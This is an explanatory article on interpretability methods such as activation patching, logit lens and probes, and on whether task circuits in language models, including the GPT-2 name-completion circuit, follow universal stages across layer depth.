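# Do task-specific circuits in language models follow a universal sequence of stages across depth?

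## Background on layers, token positions and patching

A large language model predicts what text comes next. After "The capital of France is" a good model puts most of its probability on "Paris", and after "25 + 7 =" on "32". The first prompt calls for a remembered fact and the second for a calculation, yet both go through the same layers in the same order. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) proposed that the layers do broadly the same kind of work in both cases, in four universal stages (detokenization, feature engineering, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening). Other researchers start from a single task and look for its circuit, meaning the set of components and connections that carries the task out. The circuit for adding may not have its steps at the same depths as the circuit for recalling. Comparing the two kinds of finding requires some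 knowledge of how the network works and what the usual tools measure.

### From prompt to prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer then adds something to the vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream does no processing itself. It carries information between layers, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

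Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and each earlier one, takes a weighted sum of the (transformed) streams from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at its own position. Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions, and in these models it moves it only from earlier tokens to later ones. So information computed at "France" can affect the prediction at "is" only if some head moves it there.

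The other part is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small feed-forward network that applies the same function to each position separately, so it can transform what is already at a position but cannot read from other positions. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes attention as mostly routing information and MLPs as often transforming features and retrieving facts.

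Count the layers from 0 to $L-1$ and write $x_{\ell,t}$ for the residual stream at token position $t$ as it enters layer $\ell$. Leaving out normalisation, which rescales the stream before each part, one layer does this:

$$x'_{\ell,t} = x_{\ell,t} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(x_{\ell,1},\dots,x_{\ell,t})$$

$$x_{\ell+1,t} = x'_{\ell,t} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x'_{\ell,t})$$

The attention term depends on every position up to $t$, while the MLP term depends only on position $t$. After the last layer, the output layer turns the stream at the last token position of the prompt (here "is" or "=") into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

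Models differ a lot in how many layers they have, so raw layer numbers do not compare. Among the models that Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, tested, the smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, the largest GPT-2 has 48, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32. Relative depth puts them on one scale:

$$\text{relative depth of layer } \ell = \frac{\ell+1}{L}$$

Layer 8 is at a relative depth of 0.75 in the smallest GPT-2 and about 0.19 in the largest. Relative depth can also mislead, because a step that always takes two layers would fill a sixth of a 12-layer model but a twenty-fourth of a 48-layer one, which would look like a change in how the model works. Curth and colleagues gave models short stories about family relations and found that the words for those relations became readable from the stream at around two-thirds depth in all the models, though the exact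 point differed between model families. Equal relative depth is a rough alignment between two models, precise enough to distinguish 0.2 from 0.7 but probably not 0.5 from 0.6.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run and checks whether the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe this as three runs in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. For example, the clean prompt could be "The capital of France is" and the corrupted prompt "The capital of Italy is".

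1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output, which should favour "Rome".
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one chosen activation with the saved clean one and let all later computation proceed as normal.

If the third run moves back towards "Paris", the overwritten activation carried something that separates France from Italy. The method cannot detect anything the two prompts share. It would miss a component that the model needs to produce any city name, because that component behaves the same in both runs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, count this selectivity as the technique's main advantage, since the experimenter chooses which piece of information to vary and holds the others fixed. However, a patching result holds only for the contrast that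 produced it, and even the way of corrupting the prompt can change which layers appear important.

To put a number on the swing, researchers usually take the logit difference (LD), which here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The recovery score then places the patched run on a scale between the other two:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

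Suppose, for example, that the clean run gives "Paris" a logit of 17 and "Rome" 12, a difference of 5. The corrupted run gives 11 and 14, a difference of −3, and the patched run gives 15 and 12, a difference of 3. Recovery is (3 − (−3)) / (5 − (−3)) = 6/8 = 0.75, so patching this one activation restored three quarters of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. A score of 0 would mean the patch had no effect on the logit difference, and 1 would mean it fully restored the clean difference.

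Barez and colleagues point out that the score can fall outside that range, because a patched run can overshoot the clean run or fall below the corrupted one. They also note that the score becomes very large when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ. Curth and colleagues set negative scores to zero and kept only prompts on which the corruption changed the model's top answer.

Logit difference can also give a false positive, when a patch lowers the wrong answer's logit without raising the right one's. With the same invented numbers, a different patch could leave "Paris" at 11 and lower "Rome" from 14 to 8. The difference is again 3 and recovery again 0.75. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend looking at the individual logits. They still trust logit difference more than the alternatives, because components add to logits, whereas the effect of an addition on probability depends on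 the baseline. The same +2 on a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

### Where information sits and where a model computes it

Researchers usually repeat the third run for every combination of layer and token position, each time patching the whole residual stream at that point. This gives a grid of scores. The table below shows invented scores for the France/Italy pair in a 32-layer model, with the stream patched at the output of each layer.

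| Layer (relative depth) | Recovery, patch at "France" | Recovery, patch at "is" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (0.13) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 13 (0.44) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 17 (0.56) | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 23 (0.75) | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Patches at "The", "capital" and "of" would all score exactly 0, because those tokens come before the prompts differ and their streams are identical in both runs. According to Curth and colleagues, high recovery at the changed token means that its information has not yet moved on or that the last position will get it directly from there. They take high recovery at the last position, before the final layer, to mean that the relevant information about the changed token has already arrived there. In the invented grid, attention moves this information to the last position somewhere between layers 13 and 23.

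The grid does not show what that information is. At layer 13 the stream at "France" may hold only the identity of the country, or it may already hold "Paris"; restoring either one would bring the answer back. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that an activation saved at layer $N$ of the clean run already includes the effects of every clean layer below $N$, so restoring it can repair the output even if the earlier components that produced it stay corrupted. Patching the residual stream therefore shows where information is at a given depth, but the model may have computed that information at that layer or at any layer below.

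Patching the output of a single MLP or attention head comes closer to isolating the computation, since that output is only what the one component added, though it still depends on clean inputs from earlier layers. Path patching, a finer variant, applies the patch to only one chosen later component, which helps show whether one component feeds another directly.

Patching can test different things depending on its direction. Inserting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while inserting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones are necessary. The two tests can give different results. Suppose the clean prompt is "25 + 7 =" and the corrupted prompt is "41 + 3 =". Restoring only the first operand, early on, gives the model something like 25 + 3, so "32" does not come back and the operand looks unimportant. Inserting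 41 into the clean run gives the model 41 + 7, and it loses the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such a case to an AND gate, where inserting corrupted activations finds all the parts. In an OR gate, where each of two components is enough on its own, inserting clean activations finds both components and inserting corrupted ones misses them.

### Knockout

A knockout, or ablation, removes part of a model's computation and measures how much performance drops. The experimenter may replace a component's output with zeros or with its average over a dataset, or may block an attention link so that one position no longer receives information from another. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as 1 minus the ratio of performance after the knockout to performance before it. In a hypothetical example where accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, the score would be 0.75. They advise repeating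 the test on a random set of components of the same size, because removing almost any components lowers performance somewhat.

Knockouts are less specific than patches. Zeroing an MLP that matters for English sentences in general will also break the capital-city answer, so the MLP would appear to be specific to capitals. Heimersheim and Nanda add that zero is not a special activation value for the network, and that ablation tends to push the model further from its normal operating conditions than patching does.

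Knockouts can also miss a component that matters. Some models contain backup heads, which do little until an experimenter disables the main head and then take over part of its function. In the measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, knocking out a head that normally adds 2 to the logit difference would lower it by only about 0.6. A small drop after a knockout is therefore weak evidence that the model did not rely on the component, although a visible drop is decent evidence that it did.

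### Logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the network ended there. The result is a provisional prediction:

$$\tilde{p}_{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x_{\ell+1,T})\big)$$

$W_U$ is the output matrix, LN the final normalisation, and $T$ the last token position. Curth and colleagues note that using this method amounts to assuming that all remaining layers add nothing. It takes little compute, needs no training, and shows which words score highest when the stream is read out at each layer. For the France prompt, it might show the layer at which "Paris" first ranks highest.

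The logit lens assumes that intermediate layers use the same format as the final one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) found that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that even where it seems to work, features may be represented differently from layer to layer. The paper introduces the tuned lens, which trains a small correction for each layer to predict the final output. The tuned lens therefore estimates what the residual stream will become, while the logit lens measures how close it already is to a readable answer.

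When "Paris" is missing from the lens at layer 10, the fact may still be there in a form that the output layer cannot decode. Readable words don't determine the final answer either. In almost all the models that Curth and colleagues tested, the probability on family-relation words dipped again in the last layers. The lens also changes nothing inside the network, so it cannot show that any later step depends on what it displays.

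### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. For example, one could collect the stream at "=" after layer 10 for thousands of additions like "25 + 7 =" and train a probe to output the tens digit of the answer. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) notes that researchers have interpreted a good score in several ways, including that the information is readable from the representation.

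A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations without showing that the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander et al., 2020) showed that probes reliably recover linguistic properties even from models that cannot use those properties for their task. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes one way to test for use, which amounts to a targeted knockout: remove the property from the activations and see whether the predictions get worse.

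A probe can be accurate even when the layer doesn't represent the information being predicted, because the probe may compute the answer itself. For example, if the residual stream at "=" holds 25 and 7 but nothing that represents 32, a powerful enough probe could learn to add them. One check is to train the same probe on a control task with arbitrary labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control, and a probe that does well on both is probably memorising. Simple probes are safer because they are less able to compute or memorise answers, but they can miss information that the model stores in a complicated form.

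### Why a placement needs both a layer and a position

A finding such as "the model retrieves the capital at 50% depth" gives the depth but not the token position. A five-token prompt has five residual streams at every layer, and they can be at different stages of the computation. In the invented grid, one position at layer 13 already holds all the information about France, while another holds almost none. Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the sum of 25 and 7 cannot appear at the token "25" at any layer. It can first appear at "7", and it must be at "=" for the model to predict the answer.

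A layer can do different things at different token positions, as when models reassemble a word that the tokenizer has split. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) reports that, in twelve models processing English text, a few attention heads in layer 1 carry a weak signal from the preceding token to the last piece of the word, where the MLP of the same layer combines it with that piece. In words of up to six pieces, the combining still happens at the last one, and the middle positions serve as relays. The claim that layer 1 puts words together is therefore accurate only at the last piece.

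A stage scheme assigns one function to each range of layers, whereas a circuit assigns functions to particular layers at particular token positions. Two studies can therefore correctly report different functions at relative depth 0.4 if one study's results are for the entity's token and the other's are for the last token.

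## Whole-model measurements and the stage schemes they suggest

Most of the evidence for a fixed sequence of stages comes from running models on ordinary text, rather than a specific task, and taking measurements at every layer. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* is the main work of this kind. Its June 2025 revision covers sixteen models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5), with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12 to 48 layers. It uses one million tokens of text from random parts of the Pile, a large public training corpus.

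### Deleting and swapping layers

In eight of the models, four GPT-2 and four Pythia, Lad and colleagues altered the network itself. Deleting layer $\ell$ means setting its output to zero, so that the residual stream passes through unchanged ($x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell$). Swapping means running layer $\ell+1$ before layer $\ell$. They then counted how often the altered model still ranked the same next token first, and they measured how far its whole output distribution had moved, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

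$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to token $v$. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

Without retraining, the altered models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions, except when the change was at either end of the network. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined every model, spreading the output over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, but the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Between the ends, swapping two neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting one. The pattern was much the same on three standard benchmarks.

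Lad and colleagues take the swap result as a sign that some of the operations commute, but say this needs more experiments. If layer 13 depended on what layer 12 had just written, running layer 13 first would break its computation. So on ordinary text, most neighbouring layers in the middle of the model do not depend heavily on each other.

These percentages are averages over all the tokens in the sample, so a layer that matters little on average can still be essential to one circuit. If one token in fifty needed a remembered fact, and deleting a certain layer made the model lose all of those facts, agreement with the intact model would fall by only two percentage points.

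Lad and colleagues also compared representations at different layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs relative to each other. They found blocks of adjacent layers with similar representations. They proposed stages based on these blocks and the fragility of the first and last layers.

### The four stages and their signatures

In the first stage, detokenization, the early layers supposedly combine word pieces into words and names. Lad and colleagues regard the very first layer as an extension of the embedding, which converts raw token vectors into the form that all later layers read. That would explain why deleting it is catastrophic. They treat local attention as the sign of detokenization in the layers just after it. They measured the average attention weight on the preceding 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens, and found that early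 layers strongly favour nearby tokens and that this bias fades with depth. They also found individual heads that gather word pieces. When the last four tokens of an input form one word, such as "refurbishments", head 5 in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B attends from the last piece most strongly to the first piece. It does not do this on inputs without such a word.

The next stage is feature engineering, in which layers compute properties of each token from its context. To locate this stage, Lad and colleagues trained linear probes on the Word-in-Context task, which asks whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then declined. This pattern was consistent across models, but in the five models that they plotted together, accuracy stayed below about 65% at every layer, where guessing scores 50%. The probes therefore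 indicate where word meaning is easiest to read linearly, but give little evidence of how much of the model's knowledge of word meaning is located there.

In the same layers the logit lens shows no settled prediction. Lad and colleagues measured this by the entropy of the provisional prediction:

$$H(\tilde p_\ell) = -\sum_v \tilde p_\ell(v)\,\log_2 \tilde p_\ell(v)$$

An entropy of 10 bits is the uncertainty of an even choice among 1,024 tokens, and 0 bits is certainty. It stayed high through the early and middle layers, which they interpret as features that exist but do not yet serve the prediction. (They also describe the KL divergence from the final output as "low" in these layers. That must be a slip, since their next step depends on its falling from the midpoint onwards.)

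Prediction ensembling starts at around half depth, where both entropy and KL divergence begin a steady decline. Prediction neurons appear in the MLPs at about the same point. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector $w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is, so the product $W_U w_{\text{out}}$ gives its direct effect on the logit of every token in the vocabulary. A prediction neuron has a large positive effect on a few tokens and almost none on the rest (high kurtosis and positive skew). A suppression neuron has the same pattern with the sign reversed. Prediction neurons are most common at around 85% depth and then become rarer. Phi models have five to eight times the density of prediction neurons found in GPT-2 models.

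Lad and colleagues base the term "ensembling" on a smaller experiment. They gave GPT-2 XL 24 tokens of context and trained probes on the activity of 32 prediction and suppression neurons to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes that read several neurons beat every probe that read one, and some beat the model's own accuracy. This is weaker evidence for ensembling than it sounds, because a classifier with several useful inputs will usually beat a classifier with one, whether or not the model combines those neurons in that way.

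Residual sharpening occupies the last few layers, where suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons and MLP outputs reach their largest size. The proposed function is to remove features that no longer help, which narrows the output distribution. In some Pythia models, though, entropy rises again in the final layers, which would mean that these layers make an overconfident prediction less confident. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, the version published at NeurIPS 2025, renames the stage "residual calibration". The new name fits the data better but makes the stage harder to refute, because it allows entropy to rise or fall.

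The evidence for the two later stages relies on the logit lens, which can only decode information that is already in the output layer's format. Entropy could therefore fall after the midpoint because the layers compute the answer or because they convert an existing answer into that format. The prediction neurons are better evidence, since $W_U w_{\text{out}}$ describes what a neuron writes and does not depend on decoding the intermediate residual stream.

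Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that several stages can go on at once, and that the signatures are aggregate trends over many tokens, which may hide what happens to particular kinds of token. Their 2024 version names factual recall as a case that may have its own dynamics. The NeurIPS abstract calls the scheme a "hypothesis" for interpreting computation across depth, while the 2025 revision called it a "framework". One circuit that departs from the order would therefore not refute the scheme, but if most circuits did, nobody could use the scheme to predict where in a network a given step should be.

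### How firmly detokenization is established

Of the four stages, detokenization has the most independent support, though local attention on its own is poor evidence for it. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, examined the first attention layer of GPT-2 small without running the model at all. In GPT-2 the vector that enters the first layer is the sum of a token vector $e$ and a position vector $p$. Leaving out normalisation, the score that a head gives to an earlier token $j$ from the current token $i$ therefore splits into six terms:

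$$s_{ij} = e_i W e_j^\top + p_i W p_j^\top + e_i W p_j^\top + p_i W e_j^\top + b\,e_j^\top + b\,p_j^\top$$

$W$ and $b$ are fixed by the head's weights. The first term measures affinity between two tokens regardless of their positions. Kamoda and colleagues computed it for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, with "iens" as the current token. In head 7, the two highest-scoring tokens were " sap" and "Al", which form "sapiens" and "Aliens". With " Jackson" as the current token, high scorers included " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael". Across the vocabulary, head 7's affinity scores separated common two-token sequences from the rest with an AUROC of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several other heads scored at or below chance, so only a few heads make this distinction.

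The second and sixth terms depend only on position, apart from a scaling factor, and together they favour nearby tokens. So GPT-2 small attends locally in its first layer whether or not a word is split across tokens. Detokenization requires attending to nearby tokens selectively, and Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain how the model switches this local attention off for words that are already whole. Their analysis also covers only one layer of one small model.

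It is hard to reconcile with the claim by Lad and colleagues that the first layer is a function of the current token only. Patching can settle the matter, but attention weights cannot, because a head can attend to an earlier token without bringing over anything that matters later. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) located the joining of word pieces in a few heads and the MLP of layer 1. It found that in Llama-2-7B no patch in layer 0 at the last piece had any effect, which suggests that the first layer of that model works on each token separately.

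Busigin and Pinter's experiments also include the control that attention measurements lack. They took English words that the tokenizer keeps whole and forced a split, for instance "poor" into "po" and "or", so that the model's own representation of the intact word could serve as the reference. They scored each split by its canonicity, the cosine similarity between the split word's stream and the intact word's at the second-to-last layer. In the top fifth of splits, the model made the same next-token prediction as for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the bottom fifth.

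They then paired a split that works with one that fails and ends in the same piece, such as "po|or" and "err|or", and patched activations from the first into the second. In Llama-2-7B, similarity to the word from the working split ("poor" in this example) averages about 0.43 without the patch and 0.95 in the run that works. The share of this gap that a patch closes is similar to the recovery score. Patching only the attention output of layer 1 closed 53%. To check whether early attention has this effect on any sequence, they ran the same patch on pairs of ordinary two-word sequences, such as "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure that suits both cases, the patch closed 6% of the gap for ordinary words and 51% for split words.

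The models differ more in the depth at which the process happens than in its mechanism. Busigin and Pinter patched the whole stream at the last piece, layer by layer, and recorded the first layer where the patch closed 80% of the gap. The table gives their layer numbers for six of the twelve models, with relative depth in brackets.

| Model | Positional encoding | Layers | Two-piece words | Four-piece words |
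|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | rotary | 28 | 1 (0.07) | 5 (0.21) |
| Llama-2-7B | rotary | 32 | 2 (0.09) | 5 (0.19) |
| Pythia-1B | rotary | 16 | 3 (0.25) | 6 (0.44) |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 (0.20) | 17 (0.60) |
| GPT-2 XL | learned | 48 | 7 (0.17) | 17 (0.38) |
| OPT-6.7B | learned | 32 | 10 (0.34) | 14 (0.47) |

Positional encoding is the way a model represents the order of its tokens. Models with learned encoding, such as GPT-2, add a trained vector for each position. Rotary encoding and ALiBi build the distance between two tokens into attention. For two-piece words, every rotary model reached the 80% mark by layer 3, while every model with learned encoding took until at least layer 5. Width, parameter count, tokenizer and training data did not separate the two groups. Busigin and Pinter suggest that a rotary head can pick out the previous token in one step, whereas a model with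 learned positions must first compute which token that is, but they have not tested this.

In relative depth the split is much less clean. Pythia-1B uses rotary encoding and finishes two-piece words at 0.25, later than GPT-2 XL at 0.17. The reason is visible in the Pythia family, where the models with 16, 24 and 32 layers all reach the mark at layer 3 for two-piece words and layer 6 for four-piece words. Detokenization there takes a fixed number of layers, whatever the length of the network. So "the first 6–30% of layers", the range that Busigin and Pinter give, summarises where the process ends across a set of models and does not describe a share of depth that each model sets aside. (By the relative-depth formula, OPT-6.7B slightly exceeds it even for two-piece words.)

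The number of pieces also affects how long joining takes. Joining four pieces takes until a relative depth of 0.60 in BLOOM and 0.50 in the 24-layer OPT-1.3B, by which point prediction ensembling should already have started. Lad and colleagues allow stages to overlap, but here the length of the first stage depends on the input. Within Llama-2-7B, three-piece splits that differ in the first piece take until layer 5, while those that differ only in the middle piece take until layer 3, because the information has a shorter distance to travel. The input can therefore change the depth of a step even when its function and mechanism stay the same.

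These findings are for words that were split artificially. Rare words and proper names, which the tokenizer itself splits, have no single-token version to compare against, and Busigin and Pinter leave open whether the same mechanism handles them.

### A rival division into three stages

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, divide the network into mixing, compression and refinement stages. They start from two known phenomena in the middle layers. Many attention heads there put most of their weight on the first token, which carries little information, so they move little information between the other positions (an attention sink). The representations of a text's tokens are also compressed, meaning that they vary along far fewer directions than in earlier or later layers. The researchers trace both phenomena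 to extremely large activations at the first token. In their account, early layers therefore mix information broadly across positions, middle layers compute with little mixing, and late layers selectively refine each token's representation.

| Approximate relative depth | Four-stage scheme | Three-stage scheme |
|---|---|---|
| First few layers, up to about 0.2 | Detokenization | Mixing |
| From there to about 0.5 | Feature engineering | Compression |
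| 0.5 to about 0.9 | Prediction ensembling | Compression, then refinement from about 0.85 |
| Last few layers | Residual sharpening | Refinement |

Both schemes have early layers that gather context and last layers that work differently from the rest, and refinement starts close to the depth at which prediction neurons are most common. They differ in the middle layers, where one changes from feature engineering to prediction ensembling at half depth, while the compression phase of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues continues through that point.

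The two accounts may be compatible, because the groups measured different things. One measured how readable the next token is and which neurons write to it, and the other measured attention to the first token and the spread of the representations. A network can begin to settle on its next token at half depth without any change in how much its attention heads mix information between tokens. Csordás and colleagues also found a change near the middle, using a third method. But the number of stages depends partly on the measurement, and the schemes make different predictions about circuits. If the middle layers mix little, a circuit that has to move an operand or a fact to the last token position should do so before compression begins or after it ends. The four-stage scheme has no such restriction.

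### Stages without words, and the case that most layers are alike

If the stages came from the structure of language, a transformer trained on something else should not show them. Tabular foundation models provide a test. These transformers receive a table of labelled examples, such as patients with known diagnoses, and predict the labels of new rows. They have no word pieces to join and no vocabulary to choose from, and most were trained on synthetic tables. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) adapted the language-model experiments and ran them on six of these models.

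They found similar but less pronounced stages. Four of the six models showed clear blocks of layers with similar representations. When the original output layer was applied at each depth, the quality of the model's ranking of the rows and the accuracy of its decisions jumped at different layers. The tabular models were also more sensitive than language models to swapping neighbouring layers. The stages of Lad and colleagues can carry over only loosely, since "detokenization" has no literal meaning for a table. The general pattern of gathering information early and settling on an answer later does carry over, which suggests that part of the pattern comes from stacking layers on a residual stream and has little to do with language.

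One experiment by Balef and colleagues bears directly on the evidence for prediction ensembling. They continued training a separate output layer for each depth, so that each could adapt to its layer's format. These output layers gave good predictions much earlier than the original. The earlier layers therefore already contained the information needed for these predictions, and the sudden improvement under the original output layer came largely from a change of format. If the same is true of language models, much of the fall in lens entropy after half depth reflects translation into output format. Belrose and colleagues found something similar with the tuned lens.

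Because neighbouring layers overlap so much in what they do, Balef and colleagues trained a tabular model with a single layer that runs repeatedly on its own output. It matched a six-layer model while using 20% as many parameters. This result points away from stages and fits a broader view called iterative inference, in which each layer makes a small improvement to a running estimate and most layers do much the same kind of work.

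The swapping experiments on language models give that view some support. In Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, Lad and colleagues moved layers and checked what they then added to the residual stream. Through the layers they assign to feature engineering, an MLP moved one place earlier produced an output closer to that of the layer it replaced than to its own usual output, as one would expect if the layers were interchangeable. After half depth, MLPs instead kept producing their usual output wherever they were placed, and that output had little in common with their neighbours'.

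Interchangeability holds, at best, for part of the network. The first layer is clearly special, and the MLPs of the second half seem specialised too. Balef and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues (2025), who found that removing some middle layers of a language model did limited harm, while running one middle layer several times in place of the others degraded it severely. Layers that can replace one another with little loss in performance are therefore not necessarily identical. The looped tabular model does not contradict this, because its single layer was trained from the start to run repeatedly. It shows what training can achieve in a small model for one kind of task.

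Balef and colleagues treat iterative inference and specialised circuits as compatible, which seems right given the evidence from language models. Both could hold if most layers make small, overlapping contributions to most tokens, while a few components perform specific operations only on prompts that require them. In such a network, averages over ordinary text would mostly reflect the overlapping contributions. The order of a circuit's steps would depend on which steps need the output of others, and the circuit's depth could vary with how many such steps the task requires.

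## What it means for a circuit to line up, shown on a name-completion circuit

A circuit can match a stage scheme in one respect and miss it in another, so the comparison needs three separate tests.

- Order: do the circuit's steps come in the scheme's sequence?
- Depth: does each step fall in the range of relative depth that the scheme gives to its stage? For the four-stage scheme the ranges are roughly 0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1.
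- Function: do the components do the kind of work that the stage's name describes?

The function test has to come first, because the other two tests depend on which stage a step belongs to. If a researcher assigns a head to prediction ensembling because it is at relative depth 0.7, the depth test cannot fail. The evidence for function should therefore come from interventions that show what a component reads and writes. Since relative depth is a rough scale, it seems fair to call a step misplaced only when it lies more than 0.1 outside its stage's range.

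### Why order alone is weak evidence

Information about an earlier token can reach the prediction only through attention, and an attention head can move only what an earlier component has written. Any circuit that ends at the last position will therefore write information, then move it, then use it. A scheme in which layers gather context early and predict late will match the order of stages in most such circuits, whatever their other properties.

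A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a circuit has four steps, that each lands at a random depth, and that the network divides into four equal stages. Each step can land in any of four stages, which gives $4^4 = 256$ equally likely arrangements. If nothing forces the order, only one of them puts step 1 in stage 1, step 2 in stage 2 and so on:

$$P(\text{match, order free}) = \frac{1}{4^4} = \frac{1}{256} \approx 0.4\%$$

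If each step needs the output of the one before it, whichever step lands shallowest has to be step 1. Every arrangement with one step in each stage then counts as a match, and there are $4! = 24$ of them:

$$P(\text{match, order forced}) = \frac{4!}{4^4} = \frac{24}{256} \approx 9.4\%$$

So a perfect match is 24 times as likely by chance when the steps are guaranteed to occur in order. The exact probability depends on the set-up. With the four-stage scheme's unequal ranges, it is $24 \times 0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.1$, or about 5.8%. In a 12-layer model where each step must occupy a different layer, there are 495 ways to choose four layers, and 81 of them (16%) have one layer in each block of three.

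Selection makes this problem worse. At 9.4% per circuit, someone who examined ten unrelated circuits would have a 63% chance of finding at least one perfect match. Real circuits don't place their steps at random, but these numbers are a reasonable minimum baseline for judging a match.

### The circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traces how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Across 100,000 prompts of this pattern, the model scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56.

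They worked backwards from the output with path patching, taking the substitute activations from prompts with three unrelated names. This gave them the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that those depend on, and so on down. In the example sentence the circuit works like this:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name is a repeat, along with where it first occurred.
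2. At "went", previous-token heads copy in the information that "John" came just before. Induction heads at the second "John" use this to find "went", and so produce the same signal by another route.
3. At "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy the signal to the last position, where it steers later heads away from "John".
4. Name mover heads at "to" attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.
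5. Negative name mover heads, also at "to", attend to names in the same way but lower their logits.

The full circuit has 26 heads, eight of them backups for the name movers. Replacing every other head's output with an average leaves a logit difference of about 3.10, or 87% of the original. The circuit is still incomplete, because a search found sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the whole model differently, with gaps as large as 3.09.

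Wang and colleagues also left the MLPs intact when they built the circuit. Knocking out the first layer's MLP reverses the sign of the logit difference. Knocking out any other single MLP has little effect, but knocking out all the others at once lowers the difference to −1.1. The MLPs therefore contribute something that the list of heads does not capture, which matters because much of the evidence for the later stages comes from MLP neurons.

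The choice of patching method also changes which heads are found. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary" and patched one head at a time, they detected only one of the three name movers and neither of the two main duplicate-token heads. When they instead corrupted the first "John" and "Mary", they detected all three name movers under almost every variant they tried. Someone who ran only the first experiment would conclude that the circuit starts at layer 5 or 6, but it starts at layer 0.

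### Applying the tests

The table lists each head group's relative depth, the stage the scheme assigns to that depth, and the stage that fits what the heads do.

| Head group | Layers | Token position | Relative depth | Stage by depth | Stage by function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0, 0, 3 | second "John" | 0.08, 0.33 | Detokenization, feature engineering | Feature engineering |
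| Previous-token | 2, 4 | "went" | 0.25, 0.42 | Feature engineering | Loosely, detokenization |
| Induction | 5, 5, 5, 6 | second "John" | 0.50, 0.58 | Feature engineering, prediction ensembling | Feature engineering |
| S-inhibition | 7, 7, 8, 8 | "to" | 0.67, 0.75 | Prediction ensembling | None |
| Name mover | 9, 9, 10 | "to" | 0.83, 0.92 | Prediction ensembling, residual sharpening | Prediction ensembling |
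| Negative name mover | 10, 11 | "to" | 0.92, 1.00 | Residual sharpening | Residual sharpening, with reservations |

Judged by function, the name movers fit best. Several heads promote the same token, and when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%. We would expect this redundancy from an ensemble. The fit is still partial, because name movers are attention heads that copy a word from the prompt, whereas Lad and colleagues describe MLP neurons that turn features of meaning into predictions. Duplicate-token and induction heads compute a property of a token from its context, so feature engineering describes them well enough, though that label is broad.

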